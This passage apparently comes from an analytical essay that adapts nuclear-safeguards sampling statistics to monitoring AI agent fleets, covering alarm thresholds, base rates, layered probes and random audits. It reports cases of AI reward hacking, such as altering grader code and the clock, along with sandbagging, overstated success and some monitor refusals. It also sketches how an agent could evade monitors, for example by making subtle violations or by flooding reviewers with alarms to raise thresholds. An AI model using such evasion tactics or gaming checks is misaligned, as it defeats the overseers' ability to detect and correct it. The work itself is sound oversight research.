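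Shared mistakes can also undermine a plan that has only one reviewer. The formula with s assumes that the reviewer has an independent chance of noticing each violation. That may be wrong if all 100 violations in stratum A use the same trick, since a reviewer who misses it once may miss it every time. Safeguards statisticians similarly distinguish *random* errors, which vary between measurements, from *systematic* errors, which affect a whole series in the same way. In *An Integrated Approach for Multi-Level Sample Size Determination*, Lu, Sanborn and Teichmann treat systematic errors as the main case and describe random errors as the less conservative one. With systematic errors, a larger sample can reach the target only if the instrument's own chance of detecting the defect is above that target.

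Even with good reviewers, it matters considerably whether they miss violations at random or all together. If reviewers recognize 97 percent of violations and their misses are random, stratum A needs 2,130 reviews for a 95 percent chance of detection. If they instead have a 3 percent chance of missing every violation that week, and otherwise recognize them all, the stratum needs 2,666. If that chance is 20 percent, the company cannot raise the detection probability above 80 percent in any stratum, however many sessions it reviews.

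### How well the formulas hold up

The approximation behind these sample sizes is very accurate. Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation for Attribute Testing*, compared the IAEA's sample sizes with exact ones for every case relevant to safeguards. The exact number was either the same or up to three items smaller. They recommend the exact calculation where samples are expensive, such as when inspectors have to send material to a laboratory. For the invented fleet, the exact calculation would save one review in A, one in B and none in C, out of 12,597.

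Unequal items are a more serious problem, because the formula treats every item in a stratum as if it held the average amount. Jaech and Donoho (1989) observed in *Sample Sizes for Attributes Inspection When Strata are Heterogeneous* that this is generally untrue to some extent, and they worked out how to adjust the sample when item weights differ. Norman, Krieger and Burr (2017) studied a thief who empties as few items as possible in *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans*. If weights vary, the number of items the thief must empty also varies, and so does the chance of catching the theft.

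Suppose that in stratum B of the invented fleet, a violation would do 55 units of harm in a tenth of the sessions and 5 units in the rest. The average is still 10 units, so the plan still requires 6,731 reviews. But two violations among the more dangerous sessions would together exceed the goal quantity, and the chance of finding at least one of them would be 45 percent instead of 95.

The company can fix this by splitting the stratum. The 2,600 dangerous sessions would need 2,100 reviews and the other 23,400 would need 3,256, for a total of 5,356. The company would get back its 95 percent and save 1,375 reviews. Splitting a stratum by potential harm always reduces the total, apart from rounding, because the required share of reviews rises more slowly than the harm per violation. However, the company has to be able to tell the groups apart before anyone reads the sessions, so it can split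 them by permissions or spending limits but not by the seriousness of what an agent actually did.

Planners can also test a sampling plan by simulation. A computer creates an imaginary inventory with some defects, draws a random sample, records whether the inspector would have found a defect, and repeats this thousands of times. *Stochastic Model Simulation for Evaluation Of Spent Fuel Pond Inventory Verification Sampling* (Joyce, Annadevula and colleagues, 2021) does this for an imaginary pond with 2,500 used fuel assemblies. Each assembly has 96 fuel pins and contains 2 kg of plutonium, so a thief needs 384 pins to get 8 kg. The inspectors make 100 checks with three instruments. Ten can reveal only a completely empty assembly, 65 can reveal one with about 30 percent of its pins missing, and 25 can reveal a single missing pin.

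A thief who empties four assemblies has about a 15 percent chance of being caught, since any of the 100 checks could expose the theft. The 25 precise checks are almost certain to catch a thief who takes a single pin from each of 384 assemblies. The thief does best by taking 28 pins from each of 14 assemblies. The middle instrument can't quite detect 28 missing pins in an assembly, so only the 25 precise checks can expose the theft, and the chance of detection falls to 13 percent.

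An agent trying to avoid detection could keep each violation subtle enough to get past a quick review. The company would then have to judge its plan by the number of thorough reviews alone. If only 500 of the 2,066 reviews in stratum A were thorough, the chance of finding at least one of 100 such violations would be 51 percent, rather than the 95 percent calculated by counting quick and thorough reviews equally.

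Joyce and colleagues also simulated a theft of unequal amounts from a pond of 2,000 assemblies, with four pins taken from each of 21 assemblies and 30 from each of ten others. The sampling plan was designed for a 50 percent chance of detection under the usual assumption that the thief takes the same amount from each assembly, and it achieved 91 percent. Taking unequal amounts did not help the thief in this case, but one case is not enough to show that it never would. *Evaluating Safeguards Statistical Assumptions via Stochastic Simulation* (2021) also tested the equal-theft assumption and found "significant complexity" in how well the checks for partial defects performed. The researchers removed plates from real fuel elements to see when an instrument would detect the loss, and used the results in place of the usual assumptions about its accuracy. For AI reviewers, the nearest equivalent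 would be a test with planted violations that range from obvious to subtle.

Simulation can also expose mathematical errors. An earlier paper had concluded that the order in which inspectors used their instruments might affect the chance of detection. Joyce and colleagues simulated both orders and got a 91 percent chance each time. They then found that the published formula had left ten of the falsified assemblies out of the second round of checks, and proved that the order never matters.

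A company can check its own plan this way with a short program. In *Statistical Analysis Of Convergence And Error Propagation In Stochastic Model For Safeguards* (2021), Annadevula, Aghara and colleagues ran simulated inspections in batches of 2,000 until the standard error of the detection probability fell to 0.2 percentage points. The company could use the same stopping rule, which takes about 12,000 simulated inspections for a plan with a true detection probability of 95 percent.

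## Where should the alarm threshold be set?

The sample sizes for fallible reviewers are based on an assumed sensitivity of 0.8, but a company can partly choose its reviewers' sensitivity. An AI reviewer typically gives each session a suspicion score, and the company sets the minimum score that counts as an alarm. As with the limit on a nuclear measurement, a lower threshold catches more violations but also flags more innocent sessions.

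### Shift and noise

Suppose an operator declares the contents of a container and an inspector measures them. If the operator is honest, the difference between the two figures follows a bell curve centered on zero, with a standard deviation of σ. If a thief has removed an amount Δ, the whole curve shifts by Δ. The inspector raises an alarm when the difference exceeds z(1−α) × σ, where z(1−α) is the number of standard deviations that an honest difference exceeds with probability α. For a false alarm probability of 5 percent, z is 1.645. The chance of detecting the theft is then

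1 − β = Φ(Δ/σ − z(1−α))

where Φ(x) is the chance that a value drawn from a standard bell curve is below x. A detection probability of 95 percent requires the expression in brackets to equal 1.645, so Δ has to be 3.29 times σ. Burr, Krieger and colleagues (2016), in *The impact of metrology study sample size on uncertainty*, round this to 3.3. To detect a loss of 8 kg of plutonium with 95 percent probability and 5 percent false alarms, inspectors need a σ of no more than 8/3.3, or 2.4 kg.

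| Shift Δ as a multiple of σ | Detection at α = 5% | At α = 1% | At α = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 9% | 2% |
| 2 | 64% | 37% | 14% |
| 3 | 91% | 75% | 46% |
| 3.3 | 95% | 83% | 58% |
| 4 | 99% | 95% | 82% |
| 5 | 99.96% | 99.6% | 97% |

If the shift is five times the noise, inspectors can set a very strict threshold. If it is only twice the noise, every threshold is a poor compromise, and better measurements would help more than a different threshold.

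When the inspector knows how probable each result is with and without a theft, the best test is to divide the observed result's probability after a theft by its probability without one, and raise an alarm if the ratio exceeds a limit. In 1933 the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved that no other test with the same false alarm probability is more likely to detect a theft, a result called the Neyman-Pearson lemma. In the container example, the ratio rises with the measured difference, so the best test is a threshold on that difference.

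The lemma assumes that the inspector knows what a theft looks like, but a thief can choose a method with the inspector's test in mind. Avenhaus and colleagues therefore extend the statistical test into an inspection game. AI reviewers have a related weakness. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a test of AI monitors, found that most monitors traded missed cases against false alarms. In the same study, a small model trained on 153,581 examples of known misbehavior improved mainly on similar misbehavior, and the gains did not reliably carry over to unfamiliar strategies.

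### Testing one item or a whole stratum

Inspectors can apply a threshold to each item or to a whole stratum. The item test that Burr and colleagues describe raises an alarm when the difference for any one item exceeds about three standard deviations. The threshold is strict because false alarms accumulate over many tests. An honest item has only a 0.135 percent chance of exceeding it, but the chance that at least one of 100 honest items does is 13 percent.

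In the stratum test, the inspector adds up the differences for all n measured items and scales the sum up to the N items in the stratum:

D = N × (sum of the differences)/n

This *D-statistic* estimates how much material is missing from the whole stratum. Unintentional errors in opposite directions partly cancel in the sum, while small thefts add up. The standard deviation of D is N√(σ_R²/n + σ_S²), where σ_R is the random error of one comparison and σ_S is the systematic error that all comparisons share.

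One example is a stock of 200 containers of 1 kg each, with the measurement errors that Burr and colleagues use in a simulation. The operator's and inspector's errors combine to about 5.1 percent random and 0.51 percent systematic error. By the formula, 22 measurements reduce the standard deviation of D to the required 2.4 kg.

If a thief takes 40 grams from each of the 200 containers, the total loss is 8 kg, but each theft is smaller than the error of a single comparison. With a 5 percent false alarm probability for the 22 measurements as a whole, the item test has about a 36 percent chance of raising an alarm, and the D-statistic has a 95 percent chance. If the thief empties eight containers instead, both tests have about a 63 percent chance, because detection depends almost entirely on whether the sample includes an empty container. The D-statistic does worst when the loss is confined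 to one item. If inspectors measured all 200 containers and one was empty, the item test would be certain to find it, but the D-statistic would have a 20 percent chance, since measurement errors on the other 199 could easily hide a 1 kg shortfall.

*The effectiveness of sampling plans* reports that the IAEA's sampling plans assume item tests. It examines whether inspectors who also used the D-statistic could take smaller samples, and describes the D-statistic as better at finding bias defects, the smallest kind.

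A larger sample reduces the random part of the error but has no effect on the systematic part. Even if inspectors measured all 200 containers, the systematic error would contribute about 1 kg to the standard deviation of D. Inspectors also have to estimate both errors from earlier inspections. In the simulation, planners who had only four earlier pairs of measurements typically misjudged the required sample size of 22 items by about 13. With longer records, the typical error was between six and eight items.

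For a fleet of agents, the equivalent of the D-statistic is the sum of suspicion scores. Suppose an agent slightly overstates its results in every session, raising each score by half a standard deviation. At a 5 percent false alarm rate, a single session has a 13 percent chance of raising an alarm. The sum over a week's 20 sessions has a 72 percent chance, and the sum over 100 sessions is almost certain to raise one. However, repeated testing over time produces extra false alarms.

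Systematic error limits this method too, because an AI reviewer may consistently score certain kinds of honest work as suspicious. If the error shared by all of an agent's scores had a standard deviation 0.3 times that of the random error, the chance of detection could never exceed about 51 percent, however many sessions the company added up. The company can reduce this shared error by comparing agents only with others that do the same kind of work.

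### Eighty real alarms and 4,995 false ones

Suppose an AI reviewer screens all 100,000 of the invented fleet's weekly sessions, and 100 of them are violations. With a sensitivity of 0.8, it flags 80 of the violations. With a false alarm probability of 5 percent, it also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 innocent sessions. Only 1.6 percent of its 5,075 alarms are real. The cause is the low *base rate*, the share of all sessions that are violations. Innocent sessions outnumber violations 999 to one, so even a small false alarm probability produces far more false alarms than real ones.

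The same problem can go almost unnoticed in a test. METR's *MALT* (2025) is a collection of 10,919 transcripts of agents working on software and research tasks. In 103 of them, an agent cheated without being told to, and human reviewers confirmed another 1,014 as benign. At a 5 percent false alarm rate, METR's best AI monitors caught 87 percent of the cheating. That is about 90 real alarms and 51 false ones on these transcripts, so nearly two-thirds of the alarms would be correct. In the invented fleet, 1.7 percent of the same monitor's alarms would be correct. METR cautions that the share of misbehavior in its collection is not a meaningful estimate of the base rate because of how it selected the transcripts.

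Some kinds of misconduct are much more common than one in a thousand. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) used AI judges to examine 8,600 real coding-agent sessions. Severe cases of overstating success and of evading oversight, such as adding code to a project's main version without permission, occurred in about 2 percent of sessions each. If 2 percent of the invented fleet's sessions contained violations, a quarter of the alarms would be real.

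### Working back from the alarms people can resolve

A company can choose a false alarm rate based on how many alarms its staff can handle. METR chose its 5 percent rate this way, by estimating how many false alarms its researchers had time to check during an evaluation.

If each alarm in the invented fleet took an hour to resolve, 5,075 alarms would need 127 people working 40 hours a week. Thirteen people could resolve about 500. To find out what a stricter threshold would cost, the company can turn the normal-score formula around. A sensitivity of 0.8 at a 5 percent false alarm rate corresponds to a shift of 2.49 standard deviations, since 1.645 + 0.842 = 2.49. If the scores follow bell curves, the company can keep that shift and calculate the sensitivity for any other α:

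| Alarms staff can resolve in a week | Allowable α | Violations caught, out of 100 | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,075 | 5% | 80 | 1.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.95% | 56 | 5.6% |
| 500 | 0.46% | 45 | 9% |
| 100 | 0.075% | 25 | 25% |

Raising the threshold reduces the workload by 90 percent, from 5,075 alarms to about 500, and loses less than half of the detections. If the company left the threshold where it was and the 13 people picked 500 of the 5,075 alarms at random, they would find about eight violations instead of 45.

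The company would also have to verify that its α was that low. If none of 3,000 sessions known to be innocent set off an alarm, the company could be 95 percent confident that α was below 0.1 percent. METR's 1,014 confirmed innocent transcripts are too few for this. METR presumes another 8,229 transcripts in the collection to be innocent but expects about 6 percent of those labels to be wrong, so some apparent false alarms would be correct detections.

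Setting a precise threshold may also be difficult. METR asked its monitors for a score from 0 to 10, and most of them rarely used the values in between. If nearly every score is 0 or 10, there are few thresholds to choose from. In one METR example, an agent told to speed up a program altered the clock instead, so that the program seemed to take a thousandth of the time. The monitor gave this a score of 0, so the only threshold that would have caught it is 0, which raises an alarm on every session.

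#### A different threshold for each stratum

The table shows how many of 100 violations the reviewer catches, but a safeguards plan needs to catch only one. If 100 violations in stratum A each had an independent 25 percent chance of detection, the chance of missing all of them would be less than one in a trillion. A lone violation in stratum C, where agents can move money, would be missed three times out of four. A single threshold for the whole fleet therefore sets too high a bar for an alarm in C and causes needless false alarms in A.

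The sampling rule for strata offers a remedy. It required reviewers to read a share 1 − β^(x/M) of each stratum, where x is the harm from one violation and M the goal quantity. If the AI reviewer screens every session, that expression becomes the sensitivity it needs. For a 95 percent chance of finding at least one violation whenever they add up to the goal quantity:

| Stratum | Sensitivity needed | Allowable α | False alarms a week |
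|---|---|---|---|
| A: read-only access | 3% | 0.0006% | fewer than 1 |
| B: can change code or documents | 26% | 0.09% | 22 |
| C: can move money or holds administrator rights | 95% | 20% | 800 |

Total false alarms fall from 4,995 to about 820, and the chance of catching a lone violation in C rises from 80 to 95 percent.

The figure for stratum A is too good to rely on. It depends on the far end of the bell curve, where real scores are unlikely to follow the formula, and checking it would take about half a million innocent sessions. The calculation also assumes that the reviewer's misses are unrelated. An α of 0.1 percent in A would be more prudent and would add only 70 false alarms a week. If the staff could resolve only about 500 alarms, the company could combine this with an α of 10 percent in C. That would give it an 89 percent chance of catching a lone violation in C, compared with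 45 percent under a single threshold that produced the same number of alarms.

### How AI reviewers perform

The assumed sensitivity of 0.8 is based on work by Hall and Thompson, who repeated METR's test on the MALT transcripts in October 2026. They used two models that METR had tested (GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano) and three newer ones (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash). Two other Claude models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to review the transcripts. Hall and Thompson suspected different instructions would have prevented the refusals, but they kept close to METR's wording so the results would be comparable.

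At a 5 percent false alarm rate, the strongest models caught nearly all the *reward hacking* (cheating on a task to get a better score) and around 80 percent of the *sandbagging* (deliberate underperformance). OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a news report on the study, gives 98 percent for GPT-5 on reward hacking and 71 to 81 percent on sandbagging. METR's own results a year earlier were 87 percent on reward hacking and 78 percent on sandbagging. GPT-5 was already METR's best monitor, so newer models alone cannot explain the improvement on reward hacking. METR had few examples of reward hacking and warned that its estimates were noisy.

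In one case that every model recognized, OpenAI's o3 was building a system to solve a programming problem. It noticed that its program shared some code with the program that would grade it, and changed that code so that every answer would pass. The change was visible in the transcript. Sandbagging can be much harder to see. When METR hid the agents' written reasoning from its monitors, the monitors detected reward hacking about as well as before but were worse at detecting sandbagging.

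The sandbagging results are also weaker evidence about real use. METR found no severe, naturally occurring cases, so it told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to underperform and had another model remove any mention of those instructions from the transcripts. The resulting examples are often obvious. METR expects that an agent could sandbag in ways no one could recognize from a single transcript, for example by working just as a weaker model would.

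To test reviewers outside the laboratory, Hall and Thompson added a second dataset of risky behavior by agents working for real users. The more real problems they tried to catch, the more false alarms they had to sift through, so they consider such models better suited to estimating how common misbehavior is than to catching nearly every case. OpenTools reports 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. If the false alarm rate was 5 percent, that ratio implies misbehavior in 3 to 4 percent of sessions, more than 30 times the rate in the invented fleet. If violations were rarer, there would be far more false alarms for each real catch.

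### Counting violations with an imperfect reviewer

Estimating how common misbehavior is requires less of a reviewer, because nobody has to know which alarms are real. If p is the true share of violations, the reviewer flags a share s·p + α(1 − p) of all sessions. Solving for p gives

p = (share flagged − α)/(s − α)

In the invented fleet, the reviewer flags 5.075 percent of sessions. Subtracting 5 percent and dividing by 0.75 gives the correct answer, 0.1 percent.

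This works only if the company knows α very precisely. Suppose the reviewer's false alarm rate is 5.1 percent and the company believes it is 5 percent. The estimate would then be 0.23 percent, more than double the true share of 0.1 percent. If 2 percent of sessions were violations, the same mistake would give an estimate of 2.13 percent, which is close enough for most purposes. Hall and Thompson's conclusion therefore holds for fairly common misconduct, but much less well for violations as rare as one in a thousand.

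The same caution applies to measurements from real use. If one of Zhang's AI judges wrongly flagged 1 percent of innocent sessions, false alarms would account for about half of a measured rate of 2 percent. A stricter threshold makes a count less vulnerable to such errors because it leaves fewer false alarms to subtract. People can also check a random sample of the alarms to estimate what share are real.

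### When alarms outrun the investigators

When investigators fall behind, each hour they spend on one alarm delays all the others. *Queue & AI* (2026) includes this delay in its economic model as part of the cost of checking an AI system's work. In the model, the best threshold for review rises as reviewers become busier, and falls as undetected errors become more harmful or reviews become more effective. This is consistent with a low threshold in stratum C and a high one in A.

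The delay matters most for sessions that barely count as alarms. At the 5 percent threshold, the average alarm in the invented fleet has a one in 63 chance of being real, but a session that barely reaches the threshold has about a one in 370 chance. Checking such a session is worthwhile only if finding a violation saves at least 370 times the cost of the check.

Raising the threshold whenever staff are busy is risky if someone is trying to avoid detection. An agent could set off hundreds of harmless alarms to drive the threshold up, then commit a violation that falls below it. A company can guard against this by reserving some investigators for stratum C, whatever happens in the rest of the fleet.

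False alarms can also weaken deterrence. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) models a regulator that uses AI to monitor a firm, which chooses whether to adopt a harmful practice. If the regulator catches and punishes the firm, the firm can pay to redesign the practice, and the regulator then has to detect the new version from scratch. Because the punishment is limited, the firm may comply from the start, do harm until it is caught and then stop, or keep redesigning.

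In the model, better monitoring can get the firm to stop once caught instead of endlessly redesigning its practices, but only if the regulator invests more than a certain amount. Below that amount, the regulator may catch more violations and have more work without reducing total harm, because the firm replaces each practice with another. If AI also makes redesign cheaper for the firm, the regulator has to invest even more. When people must review what the AI flags and there are too few reviewers, the false positive rate matters as much as the intensity of detection.

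Jin and colleagues assume that a firm weighs its profits against the penalties. AI agents may not do this, but the congestion does not depend on that assumption. If a company screened twice as many sessions without hiring more investigators or raising the threshold, it would get twice as many alarms and resolve no more of them.

Companies can have AI agents investigate the alarms, or add a more careful second review before each full investigation. But AI investigators are still unreliable. In *How good are slop-vestigators*, a test on a real incident involving a swarm of agents, the best models covered at most 51 percent of the findings the researchers were looking for, though they did better with more time. An AI investigator that wrongly dismisses real alarms reduces the sensitivity of the whole process. If the first reviewer catches 80 percent of violations and the investigator confirms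 three-quarters of those, the overall sensitivity is 60 percent, and the company has to use that lower figure to calculate its sample sizes.

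## How should cheap screening, random checks and full investigations be combined?

A company can afford to run a quick automated check on every session, but that check will miss subtle violations. A full investigation would find more of them but can cost hundreds of dollars per session. Nuclear inspectors face a similar choice between fast, crude instruments and slow, precise ones, and they have a rule for dividing the work between the two types.

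### Three instruments in one pond

In *Optimal Sampling Plans for Inventory Verification of Spent Fuel Ponds* (2019), Krieger, Aymanns and colleagues worked out how to divide checks among the three instruments that Joyce and colleagues later simulated. Used reactor fuel glows faintly under water. With a simple viewer, the crudest of the instruments, an experienced inspector needs three seconds to confirm from this glow that an object is a used fuel assembly. A digital camera takes a minute. The most precise instrument, a gamma-ray scanner, takes seven minutes, including two to move the assembly into place.

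Their main example is the same pond of 2,500 assemblies with 96 pins each. To reach a 90 percent detection probability, the planner starts with the thefts that only the scanner can detect. Among these, as in the simulation, the thief does best by taking 28 pins from each of 14 assemblies. The usual formula then gives 2,500 × (1 − 0.1^(1/14)), or 380 scans. The planner repeats the calculation for larger thefts, counting every instrument that would detect them:

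| Pins taken from each assembly | Fewest assemblies falsified | Instruments that detect the theft | Checks needed with those instruments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 28 | 14 | Scanner | 380 |
| 29 to 95 | 5 | Scanner and camera | 923 |
| All 96 | 4 | Scanner, camera and viewer | 1,095 |

The scans also count toward the second row, so the camera has to cover only the remaining 543 assemblies, and the viewer another 172. An exact calculation reduces the number of scans by one.

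The plan takes about 53 hours of measurement, 44 of them with the scanner. Using the scanner for every check would take 128 hours. Krieger and colleagues call even 53 hours unrealistic, but inspectors cannot make up for missing scans with more quick checks. Suppose a pond holds 2,000 assemblies with twice as much plutonium in each, and the inspectors scan 20 and look at the other 1,980 through the viewer. A thief can take 64 pins from each of three assemblies, and all three will still look like used fuel through the viewer. The inspectors therefore have only about a 3 percent chance of detecting the theft, even though they check every assembly.

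In that pond, inspectors with only the scanner and the viewer need 1,072 scans to reach 90 percent. Replacing the viewer with the camera reduces this to 560 scans and cuts the total time from about 125 hours to 79.

Reardon and colleagues found a similar pattern in fuel factories when they combined a limited number of precise pellet measurements with rod scans and yes-or-no checks of assemblies. With enough inspectors, the combination could reach its detection goal for gross defects. For smaller thefts, the chance of detection could fall below the goal even when the theft happened before the precise measurements.

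### Why agents need a different arrangement

The same rule can divide reviews of agent sessions into quick and thorough ones. Suppose a quick review in stratum B of the invented fleet reveals only violations that do at least 5 of the possible 10 units of harm, while a thorough review reveals any violation. To have a 95 percent chance of detection, the company needs 3,617 thorough reviews and 3,114 quick ones, instead of 6,731 thorough ones.

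This saving depends on subtle violations doing less harm. A thief who leaves most of the pins in place gets less plutonium from each assembly, but an agent that alters one line of code may do the full 10 units of harm in a session that looks routine. In that case, all 6,731 reviews have to be thorough.

One advantage software has over the inspectors' instruments is that it can screen every session and use the results to choose which ones deserve a closer look. In the pond plans, the inspector measures each sampled assembly once, with an instrument chosen at random. When sessions are reviewed in stages, the expensive reviews go to the most suspicious ones. The drawback is that a violation missed by the screening never reaches a better reviewer.

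### OpenAI's layers

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 29, 2026) describes a system of this kind for the company's internal traffic. It begins with *activation probes*, small programs that examine the internal values, called activations, that a language model computes for each token. Probes look for patterns that tend to accompany misconduct, and they add little computation because the model has to compute the activations anyway. According to *Rogue AI agents*, OpenAI's probes examine every token the model generates and escalate anything concerning. The next layers are a model that reviews the activity, an agent that investigates it and a further automated investigation, followed by a human response. Reportedly, a random 5 percent of the activity that the probes did not flag also goes to the next layer.

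Other developers have reached similar designs. *AI safety at the frontier*, a review of research from January 2026, describes papers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind on systems that start with probes and escalate to a language model. Anthropic's system examines a user's request together with the answer and looks for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google DeepMind's examines only the request and looks for help with cyberattacks. Known tricks for getting around the safeguards still worked more than 1 percent of the time against every method Google DeepMind tried. Both systems are meant to catch people misusing a model, so the results don't show how well probes catch a model that misbehaves on its own, or one that learns during training to avoid them.

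*Rogue AI agents* also questions whether monitoring a model's internal signals improves safety more than simpler checks on its behavior. A company can test this by comparing what its probes flag with what a reviewer finds in the same sessions without using the probes.

In tests, OpenAI's system reportedly flagged 79.6 percent of recorded incidents as urgent. Including lower-level alerts raised the figure to 90.3 and then 91.4 percent. The smallest test that could produce all three percentages would have 93 incidents, with 74, 84 and 85 detected. If the test was that size, the 95 percent confidence interval for the highest figure would be about 84 to 96 percent.

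A larger set would narrow that range, but it would still leave out the kinds of incidents that nobody has recognized, because an incident is recorded only if someone notices it. Suppose a fleet had 200 violations, half of them obvious and half obscure, and the company recorded only the obvious ones. A monitor that caught 91 percent of the obvious violations and none of the obscure ones would score 91 percent on the test, although it had caught less than half of the total. The result would be even less informative if the same monitor had originally found most of the recorded incidents.

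OpenAI also uses simulated attacks, audits of current internal traffic and red-teaming, in which people try to defeat the monitors. Simulated attacks and red-teaming can include misconduct that has never occurred, but only if someone thinks of it. Audits can reveal violations that nobody imagined, as long as the auditors do not rely on the monitors to choose what they read.

### What screening saves and what it loses

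*Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, October 2026) compared auditing every action an agent takes with auditing only the actions selected by a set of rules. Some rules match a single action, such as a particular type of shell command. Others match a sequence, such as reading sensitive data and then sending something out. When a rule matches, an AI auditor examines the action in the context of the agent's earlier actions. One "malicious" verdict or three "suspicious" ones are enough to flag the whole run.

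The researchers had an AI model write the rules and the auditor's instructions. It started with a single broad rule and revised both over five rounds, using examples of harmful runs that the system had missed and safe runs that it had flagged. They kept a revision only if it raised a score that rewarded detections and subtracted points for false alarms and token use. They then tested the result on recorded runs of workplace tasks that the system had not seen:

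| Method | Unsafe runs caught, out of 81 | Safe runs flagged, out of 68 | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit every action | 66 (81.5%) | 8 (11.8%) | 47,800 |
| Audit selected actions, before tuning | 30 (37.0%) | 9 (13.2%) | 34,000 |
| Audit selected actions, after tuning | 59 (72.8%) | 4 (5.9%) | 14,600 |

After tuning, selective auditing used 69 percent fewer tokens than fully auditing every run and caught seven fewer unsafe runs. Random selection would do much worse with the same number of tokens. An average of 14,600 tokens per run is enough to fully audit about 31 percent of runs, and choosing those runs at random would catch only about 25 percent of the unsafe ones.

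The full audit caught ten unsafe runs that the selective one missed. In five, the rules had not selected the crucial action. Two of these actions were web browser clicks recorded only by a number, which gave the rules no information about what the agent had clicked. In the other five runs, the auditor saw the relevant actions but judged them too leniently. Better rules alone would have caught about half of the missed runs.

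The detection rates also depend on the researchers' decision to count each refusal as an alarm. The auditor, Claude Sonnet 5.5, sometimes refused a request because the transcript contained harmful material. It refused one audit because the task asked for screenshots to be taken "silently", and accepted it once the researchers removed that word. Of the 59 detections by selective auditing, 14 depended entirely on a refusal. Without those 14, selective auditing's detection rate would be at least 55.6 percent, compared with at least 64.2 percent for full auditing. Both figures are minimums because an audit stopped at the first refusal and might have found something later if it had continued.

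The test set was small, and more than half of its runs were unsafe. Four false alarms in 68 safe runs are consistent with a true rate of 1.6 to 14 percent. In the invented fleet, where one session in a thousand is a violation, that would mean 1,600 to 14,000 false alarms a week. On a separate validation set, the same tuned system flagged 24 percent of safe runs. The researchers had also left out runs that were hard to classify, including those in which an agent tried something unsafe without completing it, and a real fleet would have many such runs.

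A fleet with few violations might save even more tokens, because the rules would select little from most of its sessions. Zhang and colleagues also built two simulated systems of cooperating agents and ran ten attacks and ten harmless runs in each. Selective auditing caught all 20 attacks, raised no false alarms and used 82 and 86 percent fewer tokens than full auditing in the two systems. However, the harmless runs contained few of the legitimate but sensitive operations that make real work hard to judge.

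### Estimating what the screening missed

In the workplace test, the researchers knew which runs were unsafe, so they could count the misses. A company with a live fleet does not know which sessions are unsafe. Reviewing flagged sessions shows how many alarms are real, but not how many violations the screening missed. To estimate that number, the company has to review some unflagged sessions chosen at random. The *random share* is the part of the review budget that goes to these sessions.

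Suppose the screening passes 1,000,000 sessions and the company reviews a random 5 percent of them, or 50,000. If reviewers find three violations, each represents 20 sessions, so the screening missed about 60 violations. This estimate is rough because it is based on only three cases, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 12 to 175.

Suppose instead that the reviewers find nothing. If there were d violations, the chance of missing them all would be 0.95^d, which is 5.1 percent for 58 violations and 4.9 percent for 59. The company can therefore be 95 percent confident that there are fewer than 59. A shortcut called the rule of three gives nearly the same answer. When n random checks find nothing, the true rate is probably below 3/n, which here is 3/50,000, or 60 violations in a million sessions.

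Reviewers may also fail to recognize a violation in a session they read. If f is the fraction of sessions they review, s their sensitivity and k the number of violations they find, then

estimated number missed by the screening = k/(f × s)

With a sensitivity of 0.8, three discoveries imply about 75 missed violations instead of 60. If the reviewers find nothing, the upper limit rises from 58 to 73. The upper limit for other random shares is:

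| Unflagged sessions reviewed | Most violations consistent with finding none, perfect reviewers | With a sensitivity of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 298 | 372 |
| 5% | 58 | 73 |
| 10% | 28 | 35 |
| 50% | 4 | 5 |

A sensitivity of 0.8 may be too optimistic. Violations that the screening missed are likely to be harder to recognize than average, especially if the reviewer is an AI model that tends to miss some of the same things. If reviewers recognized only 40 percent of these violations, three discoveries would imply 150 violations. Fully investigating a few cleared sessions would not establish the true sensitivity, because violations are so rare. If 500 full investigations found nothing, there could still be as many as 6,000 violations among a million sessions. The company can measure sensitivity better by planting known violations that the screening fails to flag and counting how many the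 reviewers recognize.

An AI reviewer with a 5 percent false alarm rate would also flag about 2,500 innocent sessions among the 50,000, and someone would have to separate them from the three violations. Each innocent session that the company counted as a violation would add 20 violations to its estimate.

With these corrections, the company can estimate what share of violations the screening catches. If alarms had led to 240 confirmed violations in the same period and the screening had missed 60, it would have caught 80 percent. Given the interval of 12 to 175 misses, the true share could be anywhere from 58 to 95 percent. This range is wide, but it describes the company's own fleet, including kinds of misconduct missing from its incident records.

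### Random or targeted reviews

A targeted review is far more likely than a random one to find a violation. In the invented fleet at the 5 percent threshold, one flagged session in 63 contains a violation, compared with about one unflagged session in 4,700, so a reviewer is about 75 times as likely to find a violation by reading a flagged session. Adding a 5 percent random share, with reviewers whose sensitivity is 0.8, would raise the chance of catching any one violation only from 80 to 80.8 percent. A company that cared only about catching as many violations as possible this week would do almost no random reviews.

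But without random reviews, the company would not know when its targeting had stopped working. If agents began to misbehave in a way the probes could not detect, the number of alarms would stay the same or even fall, which would look like an improvement. Random reviews also supply the examples a company needs to correct its screening. The tuning that doubled the detection rate in the study by Zhang and colleagues relied on harmful runs that the rules had missed, and outside a benchmark, someone has to find such runs before they can be used for tuning.

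A company can get some of the benefits of both by varying the chance of review. It might review 20 percent of the unflagged sessions that came closest to setting off an alarm and a smaller share of the rest, as long as every session has some chance of review. Suppose the closest tenth of the million sessions contains 40 of the 60 missed violations. Reviewing 20 percent of that tenth and 3.3 percent of the others would still take 50,000 reviews, but perfect reviewers would find eight or nine violations on average instead of three. To estimate the total, the company would count each violation found in the closest tenth as five and each one found elsewhere as 30. The estimate would be correct on average wherever the violations were, though it would be less precise if few of them were near the threshold.

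The share of unflagged sessions reviewed at random also has to reflect the possible harm. If the invented fleet's screening passed 95,000 sessions in a week and a random 5 percent contained no violations, there could still be up to 58 violations among the 95,000. In stratum A, 58 violations would do less than the goal quantity of harm, but in stratum C a single one would reach it. The company should therefore review a larger share of unflagged sessions in C. It can also pool results over time. Ten weekly samples with no violations would lower the limit from 58 violations a week to an average of about six, though a single week could be well above that average, and a new model or a change to the screening would make the earlier results a poor guide to the current rate.

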